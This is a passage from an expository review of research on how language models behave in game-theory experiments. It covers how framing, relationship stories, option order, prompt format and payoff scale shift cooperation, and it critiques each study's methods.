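Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 2 + 8*q* points on average and defecting earns 3 + 2*q*, so cooperating earns more if *q* is above 1/6, which is what "likely enough" means here. In snowdrift the two formulas are swapped, so cooperating earns more only if *q* is below 1/6.

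The four games also form a two-by-two factorial design. Swapping the 10 and the 5 changes whether exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and swapping the 3 and the 2 changes whether mutual defection gives a higher payoff than being exploited.

Lorè and Heydari published their cooperation rates only as charts. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the rates for two of the contexts off those charts. Each entry gives the percentage of cooperation with a fellow CEO, then with a friend.

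| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

When the other player was a fellow CEO, GPT-4's choices depended on the payoffs. Moving the 10-point payoff from exploitation to mutual cooperation raised its cooperation rate by 91 percentage points on average, while swapping the 3-point and 2-point payoffs changed it by only 9. GPT-4 cooperated with a friend almost every time, whatever the payoffs.

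Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 sorted the games into two groups and did not really distinguish all four. The choices alone don't establish this, because a payoff-driven player who thinks the other CEO has an even chance of cooperating would defect in the first two games and cooperate in the last two, which is nearly what GPT-4 did. The explanations that Lorè and Heydari requested separately are better evidence. In them, GPT-4 often mistook other games for the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because that game is so common in training data.

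LLaMa-2 responded to both swaps in the business context, by 63 and 20 points, but it too nearly always cooperated with a friend. GPT-3.5 mostly defected everywhere, even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. Its 17% cooperation rate in the stag hunt matches an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 1/6. But this looks like a coincidence, since GPT-3.5 cooperated at similar rates in games where that rate makes no sense.

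Lorè and Heydari ranked the influences using dominance analysis, which measures how much each variable improves a regression's fit. For GPT-3.5, all five contexts outranked all four games, but neither context nor game had much effect. The scores add up to the fit of the whole regression, which was only about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4.

For GPT-4, the games mattered more on average than the contexts, although friendship was the second most influential variable. This ranking depends on which contexts the experimenters included. Four of the five involved people who weren't friends, and GPT-4 played similarly in all four. If the experiment had included only the CEOs and the friends, changing the story would have changed GPT-4's cooperation by 54 points on average, while moving the 10 points would have changed it by 46, so the story would have ranked first.

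### A score for robustness

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues kept just those two contexts, which leaves 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cells and 7,200 choices. They call a model strategically robust if it chooses each option as often in one story as in the other. To measure this, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on how far each story's distribution of choices lies from the average of the two. They scale the divergence to run from 0 to 1 and subtract it from 1, so identical distributions score 1 and opposite ones score 0. By this formula, GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5 scores 0.93 even though its cooperation rate more than tripled between stories, so a model can score high despite a sizeable shift in its choices.

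Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues then shrank all the effects by 30% as a precaution, a figure they chose without estimating any error. With this adjustment, average robustness is 0.783 and friendship raises cooperation by 31 points, compared with 0.69 and 44 points without it. GPT-3.5 is the most robust model by this measure, mainly because it seldom cooperated in either story, and they warn against interpreting robustness as skill.

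The 95% interval around the 31 points runs from 29.7 to 31.6, but it reflects only variation among repeated answers to one text per story, so it is far too narrow for a claim about friendship in general. The reanalysis used no new model runs or records of individual answers, so it can't show whether another friendship text would have had the same effect, whether newer models behave this way, or what the models predicted the other player would do.

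### What friendship does to the payoffs

In Lorè and Heydari's prompts, the two stories use the same numbers to measure different things, although Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat the incentives as fixed. The CEO's goal is the largest profit for the firm, measured in points. The friend's goal is whatever most benefits the friendship and fits the player's own values, "measured by a subjective score in points". It is hard to see how betraying a friend could earn 10 points on that scale. Every prompt ends by asking for the highest possible score, so the model in the friendship story receives two goals that may conflict.

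This confounds the story with the payoffs a reader infers from it. Rewriting the goal would only partly remove the confound, because the word "friend" itself suggests that the two people care about each other and expect to meet again, and both can change which choice is best.

A player who values a friend's points as much as their own would value mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above at 5 + 5 = 10, exploitation in either direction at 10 + 2 = 12, and mutual defection at 3 + 3 = 6. This player should cooperate with a defector but still exploit a cooperator, so altruism turns the prisoner's dilemma into snowdrift. This happens because Lorè and Heydari's version breaks the rule that two cooperators should earn more in total than a defector and a victim. Altruism about points would not explain why GPT-4 cooperated 99% of the time, unless the model expected its friend to defect fairly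 often.

The prospect of meeting again could explain cooperation with a friend. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and a friend whom the player exploits once will defect from then on. Cooperating throughout is worth 5/(1 − δ), and exploiting the friend is worth 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is worth at least as much if δ is at least 5/7. A dislike of unfair outcomes could also explain it. If each point of advantage over a friend lowers the player's utility by more than five eighths of a point, exploiting a cooperative friend is worth less than cooperating.

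On either of these readings, a model that cooperates with a friend is responding sensibly to payoffs that differ from the printed ones. Lorè and Heydari moved towards this view in the journal version of their study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), where they write that a departure from equilibrium should count as sensitivity to context rather than irrationality.

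### Telling the explanations apart

Expecting a friend to be more cooperative can't fully explain the models' choices. For a player who takes the points at face value, that expectation is a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt but a reason to defect in snowdrift. Yet in snowdrift, GPT-4's cooperation rate rose from 0 to 99% when the other player was a friend instead of a CEO, and LLaMa-2's rose from 14% to 93%.

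A more direct test is to ask the model, in a separate session, how likely the other player is to cooperate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the letter attached to an option biased a model's choice, and that the bias shrank when the model first stated its beliefs about the opponent. Lorè and Heydari's study has a problem with letters too, because it never swapped C and D, which are also the usual textbook abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect".

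All five of Lorè and Heydari's prompts told the model that the game happens only once, and friendship still had an enormous effect. But this is a weak test of whether the future matters, because in the friendship prompt only the decision is a one-time event. The friendship continues, and each friend learns what the other chose. GPT-4's stated reasons, when asked, were that the lack of a second chance made cooperation more prudent and that the value of the friendship "would carry weight beyond this interaction". Lorè and Heydari caution that such explanations may not match how the model reached its choice. A better experiment would vary the relationship and the future independently, by including friends who will never meet again or learn each other's choices, and strangers who will.

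A manipulation check that asks the model to restate the payoffs would have caught an error by LLaMa-2, which in one sample explanation gave the reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's delight as 3 points instead of 10. It would not have caught GPT-3.5's error, because GPT-3.5 listed the payoffs of that game correctly before writing that 2 points is more than 3. A model could also repeat every number correctly and still treat exploiting a friend as the worst outcome, so the experimenter should also ask it to rank the four outcomes, all things considered. If the ranking changes between the stories and the choices change with it, the model is probably playing a different game in each story.

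*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied whether newer models saw a story, numerical payoffs, or both. Its stories include 490 prisoner's dilemmas about AI risks, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. When the models saw only the story, two copies of the same model both cooperated in an average of 47% of these dilemmas across 15 models. The rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding numerical payoffs to the story raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When the models saw only the payoffs, 91% of their answers in the prisoner's dilemma matched the equilibrium, which is to defect.

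Cobben and colleagues think that explicit payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. The numbers may also have corrected what the models had inferred from the story, or made a textbook game easier to recognize. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that the story and the payoffs still push newer models toward different choices.

### Enemies, competitors and pre-filled answers

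*Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) used a much lighter frame. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or of GPT-4 played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 28, 20, 8 and 0 for ten rounds, with one moving first in each round. The instructions described the other player in one of three ways: neutrally, as someone who shared an enemy with the model, or as a competitor. They did not tell the model to maximize its points. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with human results from an earlier experiment that used the same payoffs and frames.

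| Frame | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0 | 99.5 | 74.3 |
| Joint enemy | 86.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Competition | 76.6 | 41.2 | 57.3 |

Calling the other player a competitor reduced cooperation in all three groups. GPT-4, the more capable model, reacted more strongly than GPT-3.5. It also seems to have reacted more strongly than people, but the comparison is unfair because the people played once. The models' figures are averages over ten rounds, in which an early defection can provoke many later ones.

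Engel and colleagues also paired GPT-4 with human participants, with GPT-4 always moving first. The frames made less difference in these pairings, and cooperation was highest when the players had a joint enemy. Between 32% and 44% of the people defected in the first round, depending on the frame, and GPT-4 responded by cooperating less. The frame had no significant effect on what people did. Engel and colleagues suggest that playing against a machine is itself such a strong frame that the wording has little effect.

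The design avoids giving the model a different goal in each story, but "competition" still changes the payoffs a reader infers, because a competitor wants to finish ahead. If only the difference in points matters, exploiting a cooperator is worth +28, being exploited is worth −28, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so there is no longer a reason to prefer mutual cooperation. The friendship story has the same confound in the opposite direction.

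Some of these effects may come from the wording rather than the relationship. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that models can react to changes that leave a game formally the same, such as multiplying all the payoffs. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured how much a single sentence can change models' behavior when the payoffs and the other players stay the same.

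Montero-Porras and colleagues used two games for four players, each played once. In the common-pool game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and every token is worth less as the total taken rises. In the threshold game, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and the players lose their contributions if the total falls short of 60. The prompt showed a pre-filled choice, followed by one of four sentences, each of which left the model free to change it. The researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from seven models, with reasoning switched off in the GPT models. They calculated how much the probability of the pre-filled value rose compared with a prompt that had no pre-filled choice.

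In the common-pool game, the average gain was 53 percentage points with a neutral sentence, 70 when "the system" suggested the value, and 42 when the sentence told the model to select whatever number it preferred. In the threshold game, the gains were 41, 32 and 15 points, in the same order. Individual models could vary much more. The probability that Qwen3.5-9B took a suggested 26 tokens was 27% after the neutral sentence, 90% after the system's suggestion, and 0% when it was told to select whatever number it preferred.

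A model might also treat a default as evidence of what the other players are likely to do. In the threshold game, this could justify following the default, since four contributions of 15 reach the threshold exactly. But it cannot justify taking 26 tokens in the common-pool game, where a payoff-driven player who expected the other three to take 26 each would take only 7.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than which model is answering, which seems too strong. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly followed the defaults in the threshold game under any wording. In the common-pool game, GPT-5.1 took the suggested 26 tokens with a probability of at least 92% after each of the four sentences, while Llama 3.3 70B almost never took them.

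## Dilemmas written by a model about allies and enemies

If an experimenter writes one story about a friend and one about a fellow CEO, a difference in cooperation may come from the friendship or from something else in the two texts. With hundreds of stories for each relationship, any single text would matter less, and a language model can easily write that many. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) built an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma this way. They crossed ten topics, such as sporting events and global politics in the fifth century, with two kinds of world (real or imaginary) and three relationships (allies, neutral acquaintances or enemies). A model wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, answered each of the 6,000 stories twice.

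### How Llama wrote the stories

Llama 3.3 70B was the writer as well as one of the respondents. For each cell, for example real-world allies in international business, the procedure had five steps:

1. The prompt gave Llama the topic, world and relationship, plus the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
2. Some levels came with further instructions. In the real world, the characters had to be current or historical figures who could plausibly have interacted as the story describes.
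3. Llama was not to state the payoffs, but each side's outcome had to depend on both decisions.
4. Llama wrote ten stories at a time. When Robinson and Burden asked for 20, it often returned fewer or started to repeat characters and plots.
5. Llama summarized each new story in one line, and the prompt for the next batch included these summaries and asked for stories that were meaningfully different.

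Each story ends with a role for the reader and a decision between A and B. The models answered each story in two fresh sessions at temperature zero, one with A as the cooperative option and one with B, and justified each choice. Their instructions were to consider only the given context and not any future dealings.

New stories largely prevent verbatim contamination, but models can still recognize the underlying game. Depending on the model, 16.5% to 70.5% of justifications mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates differed only slightly between answers with and without such a mention.

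### Relationship, world and topic

GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies, 61% with neutral parties and 44% with enemies. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%, and Claude cooperated 65% of the time with allies and 53% with neutral parties. For every model except GPT-4o, the topic of the story had a larger effect than the relationship. Llama, for example, cooperated in 26% of the stories about sporting events and 75% of those about global politics in the twenty-first century.

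On average, it made little difference whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both, and the other two models' rates differed by at most 4 points. But in stories about fifth-century politics between allies, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one, and the other models showed similar drops. This is one of 30 combinations of topic and relationship, so a 61-point drop lowers the average for imaginary worlds by only 2 points. Since GPT-4o's overall average hardly changed, its cooperation must have risen in other combinations by nearly as much in total.

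Robinson and Burden leave the cause of this drop open. It is hard to identify because the real and imaginary stories differ in more than their setting. A story about real fifth-century allies needs two documented leaders on good terms, and there can't be many such pairs, so some of the 100 stories may repeat the same few plots. Imaginary stories don't have this limit. In one published example, two allied nations choose between developing elemental magic and exploring ancient artifacts.

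Similar plots also affect the error bars. The published 95% intervals for each relationship are about 2.2 points either way, the width expected from 2,000 independent stories, so Robinson and Burden did not count repeated answers as new scenarios. But stories from the same batch share a writer and a prompt, so the answers to them may be correlated. If the correlation within a batch of ten were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7 and the interval would widen to about 4.2 points either way. GPT-4o's 28-point gap between allies and enemies would still be far too large to attribute to sampling error.

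Robinson and Burden next trained a classifier to predict each decision from four variables: topic, world, relationship and whether the cooperative option came first. They evaluated it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of cooperation than to a randomly chosen case of defection. Suppose it gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two stories where the model cooperated, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two where it defected. There are four ways to pair a cooperation with a defection, and the classifier ranks three of these pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

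The classifier scored 0.78 for GPT-4o, 0.79 for Claude and 0.83 for Llama. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 70–74% of the time. A second classifier, which used a numerical representation of the whole text, scored only a little higher, reaching 0.89 for Llama. Robinson and Burden conclude that the four variables capture most of what is predictable about the choices.

Even the small gain from the full text may be overstated. Robinson and Burden split the data at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and every story occurs twice. Unless they kept both versions of a story in the same set, most of the test stories also appeared in the training data. The test stories also came from the same 60 cells as the training stories, so neither score measures how well choices can be predicted on a new topic.

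### What else changes with the relationship

In a traditional factorial survey, the experimenter fills the blanks in a fixed template, so "ally" and "enemy" appear in otherwise identical texts. Here, Llama writes a different story when "ally" changes to "enemy", so the characters, vocabulary and options change too. Averaging over 100 stories removes random differences, but averaging over even 10,000 per cell wouldn't remove differences that Llama introduces whenever it writes about enemies.

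The nine published examples suggest that such differences exist. In both stories about enemies in an imaginary world, the cooperative option is to work with the enemy. The alternative is to seek a monopoly in one story and to fight a battle in the other. In the five stories about allies, the cooperative option is to attach strict conditions to loans, endorse a candidate in an American election, station more troops in Europe, build a range of smart-home devices, or develop elemental magic. Of these, only stationing troops contributes much to a joint effort. Nine examples can't show how common this pattern is among 6,000 stories, but if it is common, the comparison between allies and enemies is partly a comparison between policy choices and choices about war and peace.

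The payoffs may change as well. In Robinson and Burden's main example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are on friendly terms, and each chooses between strict and flexible loan conditions. The model plays the head of the IMF.

| IMF | World Bank | Intended payoff for the IMF | Outcome for the IMF in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Strict | 5 | A short-term advantage in influence |
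| Strict | Strict | 3 | Moderate success in promoting economic stability |
| Flexible | Flexible | 1 | Significant challenges, a strained partnership and limited progress |
| Strict | Flexible | 0 | Frustration and concern about its strategy |

The story is a prisoner's dilemma only if a short-term advantage in influence is better than moderate success at the IMF's actual job, and frustration is worse than a strained partnership with limited progress. Many readers would reject the first ranking, and the second isn't obvious either. A reader who rejects only the first is playing a stag hunt, one who rejects only the second is playing snowdrift, and one who rejects both is in the prisoner's delight. The story could therefore be any of the four games that Lorè and Heydari used.

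The options also differ as policies. In this story, cooperating means lending on strict conditions. A model that favours easier terms for developing countries would choose flexible loans, and the experiment would record that choice as defection against an ally.

Other published stories fail more clearly to match the intended game. In one, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden consider endorsing an American candidate. The text gives no benefit to a leader who stays neutral while the other endorses, so there is no temptation to defect. In a story about the Eastern Roman and Sassanid empires, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both bring "moderate growth", although one of them includes a costly war. Option A in this story is to build up the army, which exploits the other side, while A is the cooperative option in the other eight stories. Unless this is the swapped version, the scoring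 would count an arms build-up as cooperation. A story about Apple and Google explicitly states the payoffs as happiness levels of 3, 0, 5 and 1, against the instructions. The story about elemental magic does rank its four outcomes as intended.

Errors of this kind would only add noise if they were equally common for allies and enemies. But a model writing the dilemmas might well make betrayal less profitable between allies, as in the IMF story, and more profitable between enemies. Models would then cooperate more with allies even if they based their choices only on the outcomes. The high AUROC can't rule this out, because the relationship would predict the choice just as well if it acted only by changing the outcomes in the story.

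A manipulation check could show whether the stories present the same dilemma in all three relationships. People who don't know the hypothesis would read each story without the labels "ally" and "enemy" and rank the four outcomes by how good they are for the main character. The experimenter could then discard stories with the wrong ranking and check that the remaining ones have similar gaps between outcomes in each relationship.

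Cobben and colleagues did part of this for their stories about AI risks. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,816 scenarios with numerical payoffs, then graded each for realism and for whether it could be mistaken for a different game, and 84.5% passed. In a mechanical test of the remaining scenarios, 99.7% had payoffs in the right order. That test covers only the numbers, but two people also classified 30 scenarios from the text alone and agreed with each other on 26. The texts make this fairly easy. In the one about autonomous weapons, the narrator calls being left behind "by far my worst case" and a lead over the rival "my best outcome". Stating the ranking makes the game harder to mistake for another, but it also makes the scenario look more like a textbook exercise.

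### Generated stories and fixed templates

A fixed template avoids most of these problems because it can produce minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in only one word. But Robinson and Burden chose generated stories for a good reason, since a result from one template may hold only for that template.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found an extreme case in which reformatting a prompt changed how often models cooperated. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma after reading a description of themselves as strategic players who look for patterns to exploit. They cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the description was a short paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. Reformatting also had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 but very little on DeepSeek V3.2.

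The switch to bullets also changed the wording, although Ye and colleagues treat it as a change of format only. The paragraph ends by telling the player to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate line telling it to stay strategic and competitive, which may put more weight on competing. The two copies also reacted to each other for ten rounds, so the effect could escalate. Against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, the switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 points on average instead of 75. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to a vignette with a single choice, where this escalation can't happen, but it is still about the size of GPT-4o's gap between allies and enemies.

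An experimenter can combine the two methods by having a model write, say, 50 stories about neutral parties and then changing only the sentence that describes the relationship. Each story has an ally, a neutral and an enemy version, with the same plot and options in all three. The experimenter would have to leave out plots that don't suit all three relationships, such as planning a range of smart-home devices together, which sworn enemies rarely do. The word "ally" would still alter the payoffs a reader infers, as "friend" did in Lorè and Heydari's prompts, but the stated outcomes would no longer differ between versions.

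### Option letters and their order

Swapping the options changed the decision in 15% of the stories for Llama and Claude and in 21% for GPT-4o. In most cells the models cooperated less when the cooperative option was B and came second. The difference was usually small, but in five cells GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell by more than 30 percentage points.

Because Robinson and Burden used both versions of every story, this bias cancels out of their averages. It can still hide part of an effect. A story where the letter decides the answer counts as one cooperation and one defection, whoever the other party is. More such stories move all the cooperation rates closer to 50% and shrink the gap between allies and enemies.

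The swap changed the letter and the position together, so it can't show which one the models responded to. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied them separately. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so an unbiased respondent would pick each position and each letter about half the time. The experiment crossed five two-level factors: the type of label (letters or symbols), the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, and whether the model had to explain its answer. The 32 versions of 180 problems made 5,760 prompts.

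GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time and preferred the label B to C 74% of the time. Replacing letters with symbols such as % and * reduced the label bias but worsened the order bias, raising the share of choices that went to the first option from 54% to 73%. Asking for an explanation reduced both biases but did not remove them. Llama 3.1 had similar biases, but different prompts brought them out most strongly, so a wording that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

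In a second experiment with 64,800 prompts, Brucks and Toubia added a sentence explaining that they had randomized the order and labels, but this didn't remove the bias. GPT-4 still picked the first option 64% of the time, while Llama 3.1 switched to favouring the second. Only taking the majority answer across all 32 versions of a problem removed the bias.

These results come from older models and a task with no social content, but newer work on games finds similar biases. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reversed the order of options A and B and found that the extra probability stayed with the letter A instead of moving to whichever option came first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) drew one of six pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F or Q and X, for each trial and randomized the order of the options in every round.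 Given the result with symbols, randomizing the order is essential when the labels are unusual. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, always listed A before B in its main experiment on four games, and calls the possible effect an unresolved question.

### Two hospitals with the same payoffs

A model that ignored every change to a prompt would pass all these tests of order and format, but it would be useless for studying social decisions because some changes should affect its choices. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) therefore propose a standard they call selective robustness. It requires the model's behaviour to stay the same when only the presentation changes, and to shift in a direction specified beforehand when a relevant fact about the social world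 changes.

In their experiment, the model manages emergency supplies at Hospital A and decides whether to transfer a batch to Hospital B or keep it. The manager of Hospital B faces the same choice at the same time. Every prompt shows the same payoff table, again with 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and transferring is the cooperative option. The relevant fact is who is responsible for the supplies. In the regional version, one shared arrangement covers both hospitals' supplies, while in the local version each hospital has its own arrangement.

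Greiche and colleagues expected more transfers in the regional version. The payoff table supports this if a regional manager should care about both hospitals. Transferring raises the combined points from 5 to 6 if the other manager transfers, and from 2 to 5 if the other retains. The printed payoffs stay the same, but the manager's responsibility changes whose points count. That change is the factor under study here, whereas a similar change in the friendship stories was unintended.

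They crossed the two versions with five kinds of context:

- Minimal context adds nothing.
- Neutral padding adds irrelevant details, such as the electronic inventory system.
- Generic background describes the manager's job, for example the two assistants.
- Descriptive grounding explains which shortage procedure, regional or local, covers the decision.
- Normative grounding adds that the manager's role requires following that procedure.

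Each text came in four formats: prose, bullets, a table of fields and values, and reworded prose, for a total of 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 cells. Greiche and colleagues ran each cell ten times on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off, and took the probability of a transfer from the model's first-token probabilities.

They measured sensitivity to format as the average absolute difference between the original prose and the three other formats, averaged over the regional and local versions. They measured responsiveness as the regional transfer probability minus the local one, averaged over the formats. The table gives both in percentage points. An ideal model would score near zero on sensitivity and clearly above zero on responsiveness.

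| Context | Sol: sensitivity | Sol: responsiveness | Terra: sensitivity | Terra: responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Neutral padding | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| Generic background | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| Descriptive grounding | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| Normative grounding | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

With minimal context, an experimenter who used only one format could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose. The regional arrangement raised Sol's transfer probability by 23 points in prose, 11 in bullets, 93 in the table of fields and 8 in reworded prose. For Terra, the effects in the same order were +37, −18, +52 and +83 points, so the direction also depended on the format.

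Once the text explained which procedure applied, Sol came close to the ideal. Its transfer probability was between 78% and 99% in all the grounded regional cells and at most 0.1% in the local ones. Terra also responded strongly, but it remained sensitive to format. Under normative grounding, nearly all of that sensitivity came from one cell, the local version in reworded prose, where Terra's transfer probability was 89.9%, compared with below 1% in three other formats.

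The rewording was slight. The original text reads "Your role requires you to follow Hospital A's local shortage procedure when deciding" how to manage the batch, and the reworded text puts the clause about deciding first. The other sentences have similar changes, all made at once, so the results don't show which one mattered. The effect of the reworded prose on Terra also depended on the context. With minimal context, it gave the lowest transfer probability of the four local formats, 16.8%, but with each of the four longer contexts it gave the highest, at least 84%.

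Greiche and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, and it has one important confound. The sentences in the grounded contexts explain the procedure, but they also repeatedly mention the difference between regional and local arrangements. The models' responses may reflect an understanding of how the rule applied, or simply the added emphasis on the difference. Adding a condition that repeats the regional or local fact without connecting it to the decision would help separate these explanations. The prompts also always listed the transfer option first, and no independent readers checked that the four formats meant the same thing.

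The published intervals cover only repeated calls to the same prompts about one pair of hospitals. A model with a high responsiveness score also doesn't necessarily respond as people would. People might be only moderately more willing to transfer supplies under a regional arrangement, in which case a jump from 0% to nearly 100% would be in the right direction but far too large. Greiche and colleagues suggest checking this by putting the same decision to human participants.

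## Choices when the sums at stake grow

Greiche and colleagues kept the payoff table fixed and changed who was responsible for the supplies. Other experimenters keep the story and multiply every payoff by the same number. This preserves the ranking of the outcomes and the best reply to each move, so a player who cares only about expected points should choose the same way at any scale. People often choose differently when the scale changes, and results for language models differ on the direction of the effect.

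### Yen in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) repeated an experiment that Yamagishi and colleagues had run on 162 Japanese students in 2016. Each player receives X yen and either keeps it or sends it to a stranger, who gets double the amount. If both players cooperate by sending the money, each ends up with 2X. If both keep it, each has X. A player who keeps it while the other sends it ends up with 3X. Sending costs a player X whatever the other does. The students played 30 games without learning the outcomes, ten each at 100, 200 and 400 yen, and cooperated less as the sum rose.

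Only some kinds of generosity fade as the sum grows. Someone who gets a fixed satisfaction from behaving well, worth 150 yen to them, will send 100 yen but keep 200. Someone who values a stranger's yen at 60% of their own gets 1.2X in value from sending X, so they send it at any stake. Yamagishi and colleagues called the pattern of sending small sums but keeping large ones moral bargain-hunting. They found it only when the same people faced all three sums. When different people saw different sums, the size made no difference.

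Giving each sum to a model in a fresh session is like giving each sum to different people, so it might miss an effect of this kind. Polachek and colleagues therefore put three games into one conversation, each with a new stranger, and ran 400 conversations per model. They also spelled out all four payoffs, because in earlier trials the models had failed to work them out from the rules. The working-paper version, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc's *Homo-Silicus* (2024), lists these cooperation rates in percent:

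| Sum | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 52.7 | 8.4 | 56.9 |
| 200 yen | 59.6 | 8.8 | 60.4 |
| 400 yen | 63.7 | 7.4 | 64.7 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini seem to do the opposite of the students. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which the published version added, hardly ever cooperated. A model that cooperates 8% of the time can't cooperate much less, so a flat rate at that level is weak evidence of how stakes affect its choices.

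The rise for GPT-3.5 and Gemini may come from the order of the games. GPT-3.5 sent the money 75–85% of the time in the first game of a conversation and 20–30% in the last, whichever sum came first. Averaging over orders would cancel this effect if each sum appeared equally often in each position, but Polachek and colleagues used only four of the six possible orders: 100–200–400, 400–200–100, 200–400–100 and 100–400–200. The 100-yen game always came first or last, while the other two sums each came in the middle twice.

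Suppose the sums had no effect on GPT-3.5's choices, and it cooperated 80% of the time in the first game, 70% in the second and 25% in the third. (The 70% is a guess; the other two figures lie within the reported ranges.) If the four orders were equally common, its average would be (80 + 25) / 2 = 52.5% at 100 yen and (80 + 70 + 70 + 25) / 4 = 61.25% at both 200 and 400. Those figures are close to the real ones, so the order of the games could have produced most of the apparent effect of the sums. Using all six orders would have prevented this.

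The rise also depended on the wording. When the prompt called the options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", with the same payoffs, GPT-3.5 cooperated 49%, 58% and 47% of the time as the sum grew. GPT-4 cooperated in none of its 1,189 valid answers.

### Offers with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below 20% of the sum, and proposers offer about 40% on average. The offer alone doesn't show the motive, since a proposer may want to share or fear a refusal.

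In the dictator game, the responder has no veto, so the proposer's split takes effect. Fear of refusal therefore cannot explain what a person gives in that game, but it probably explains any extra they offer in the ultimatum game. For example, suppose responders in the ultimatum game accept an offer of 10% three times in ten and an offer of 40% nine times in ten. A selfish proposer can expect to keep 0.3 × 90 = 27% of the sum with the low offer and 0.9 × 60 = 54% with the high one, so they would offer 40%, even though they would give nothing as a dictator.

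Larger sums should make responders less willing to refuse low offers, because refusing a tenth of 20 rupees costs 2 rupees and refusing a tenth of 20,000 costs 2,000. Andersen and colleagues tested this in villages in northeast India in 2011, with sums worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums rose, responders refused low offers less often and proposers offered a smaller share.

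*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models on both games, using the Indian instructions and adding a stake of 200,000 rupees. The study crossed the two games with two levels of prior wealth and five stakes, and put each combination to each model 150 times. Each entry below shows the average percentage given as a dictator, then the percentage offered as a proposer.

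| Respondent | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (proposers only) | 24 | 17 | 14 | 12 | not run |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 / 50 | 39 / 44 | 13 / 43 | 27 / 42 | 47 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 / 45 | 23 / 35 | 25 / 37 | 13 / 37 | 17 / 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 / 9 | 21 / 39 | 20 / 39 | 13 / 28 | 16 / 10 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 / 23 | 10 / 37 | 1 / 8 | <1 / 14 | 0 / 13 |
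| DeepSeek-R1 | <1 / 6 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
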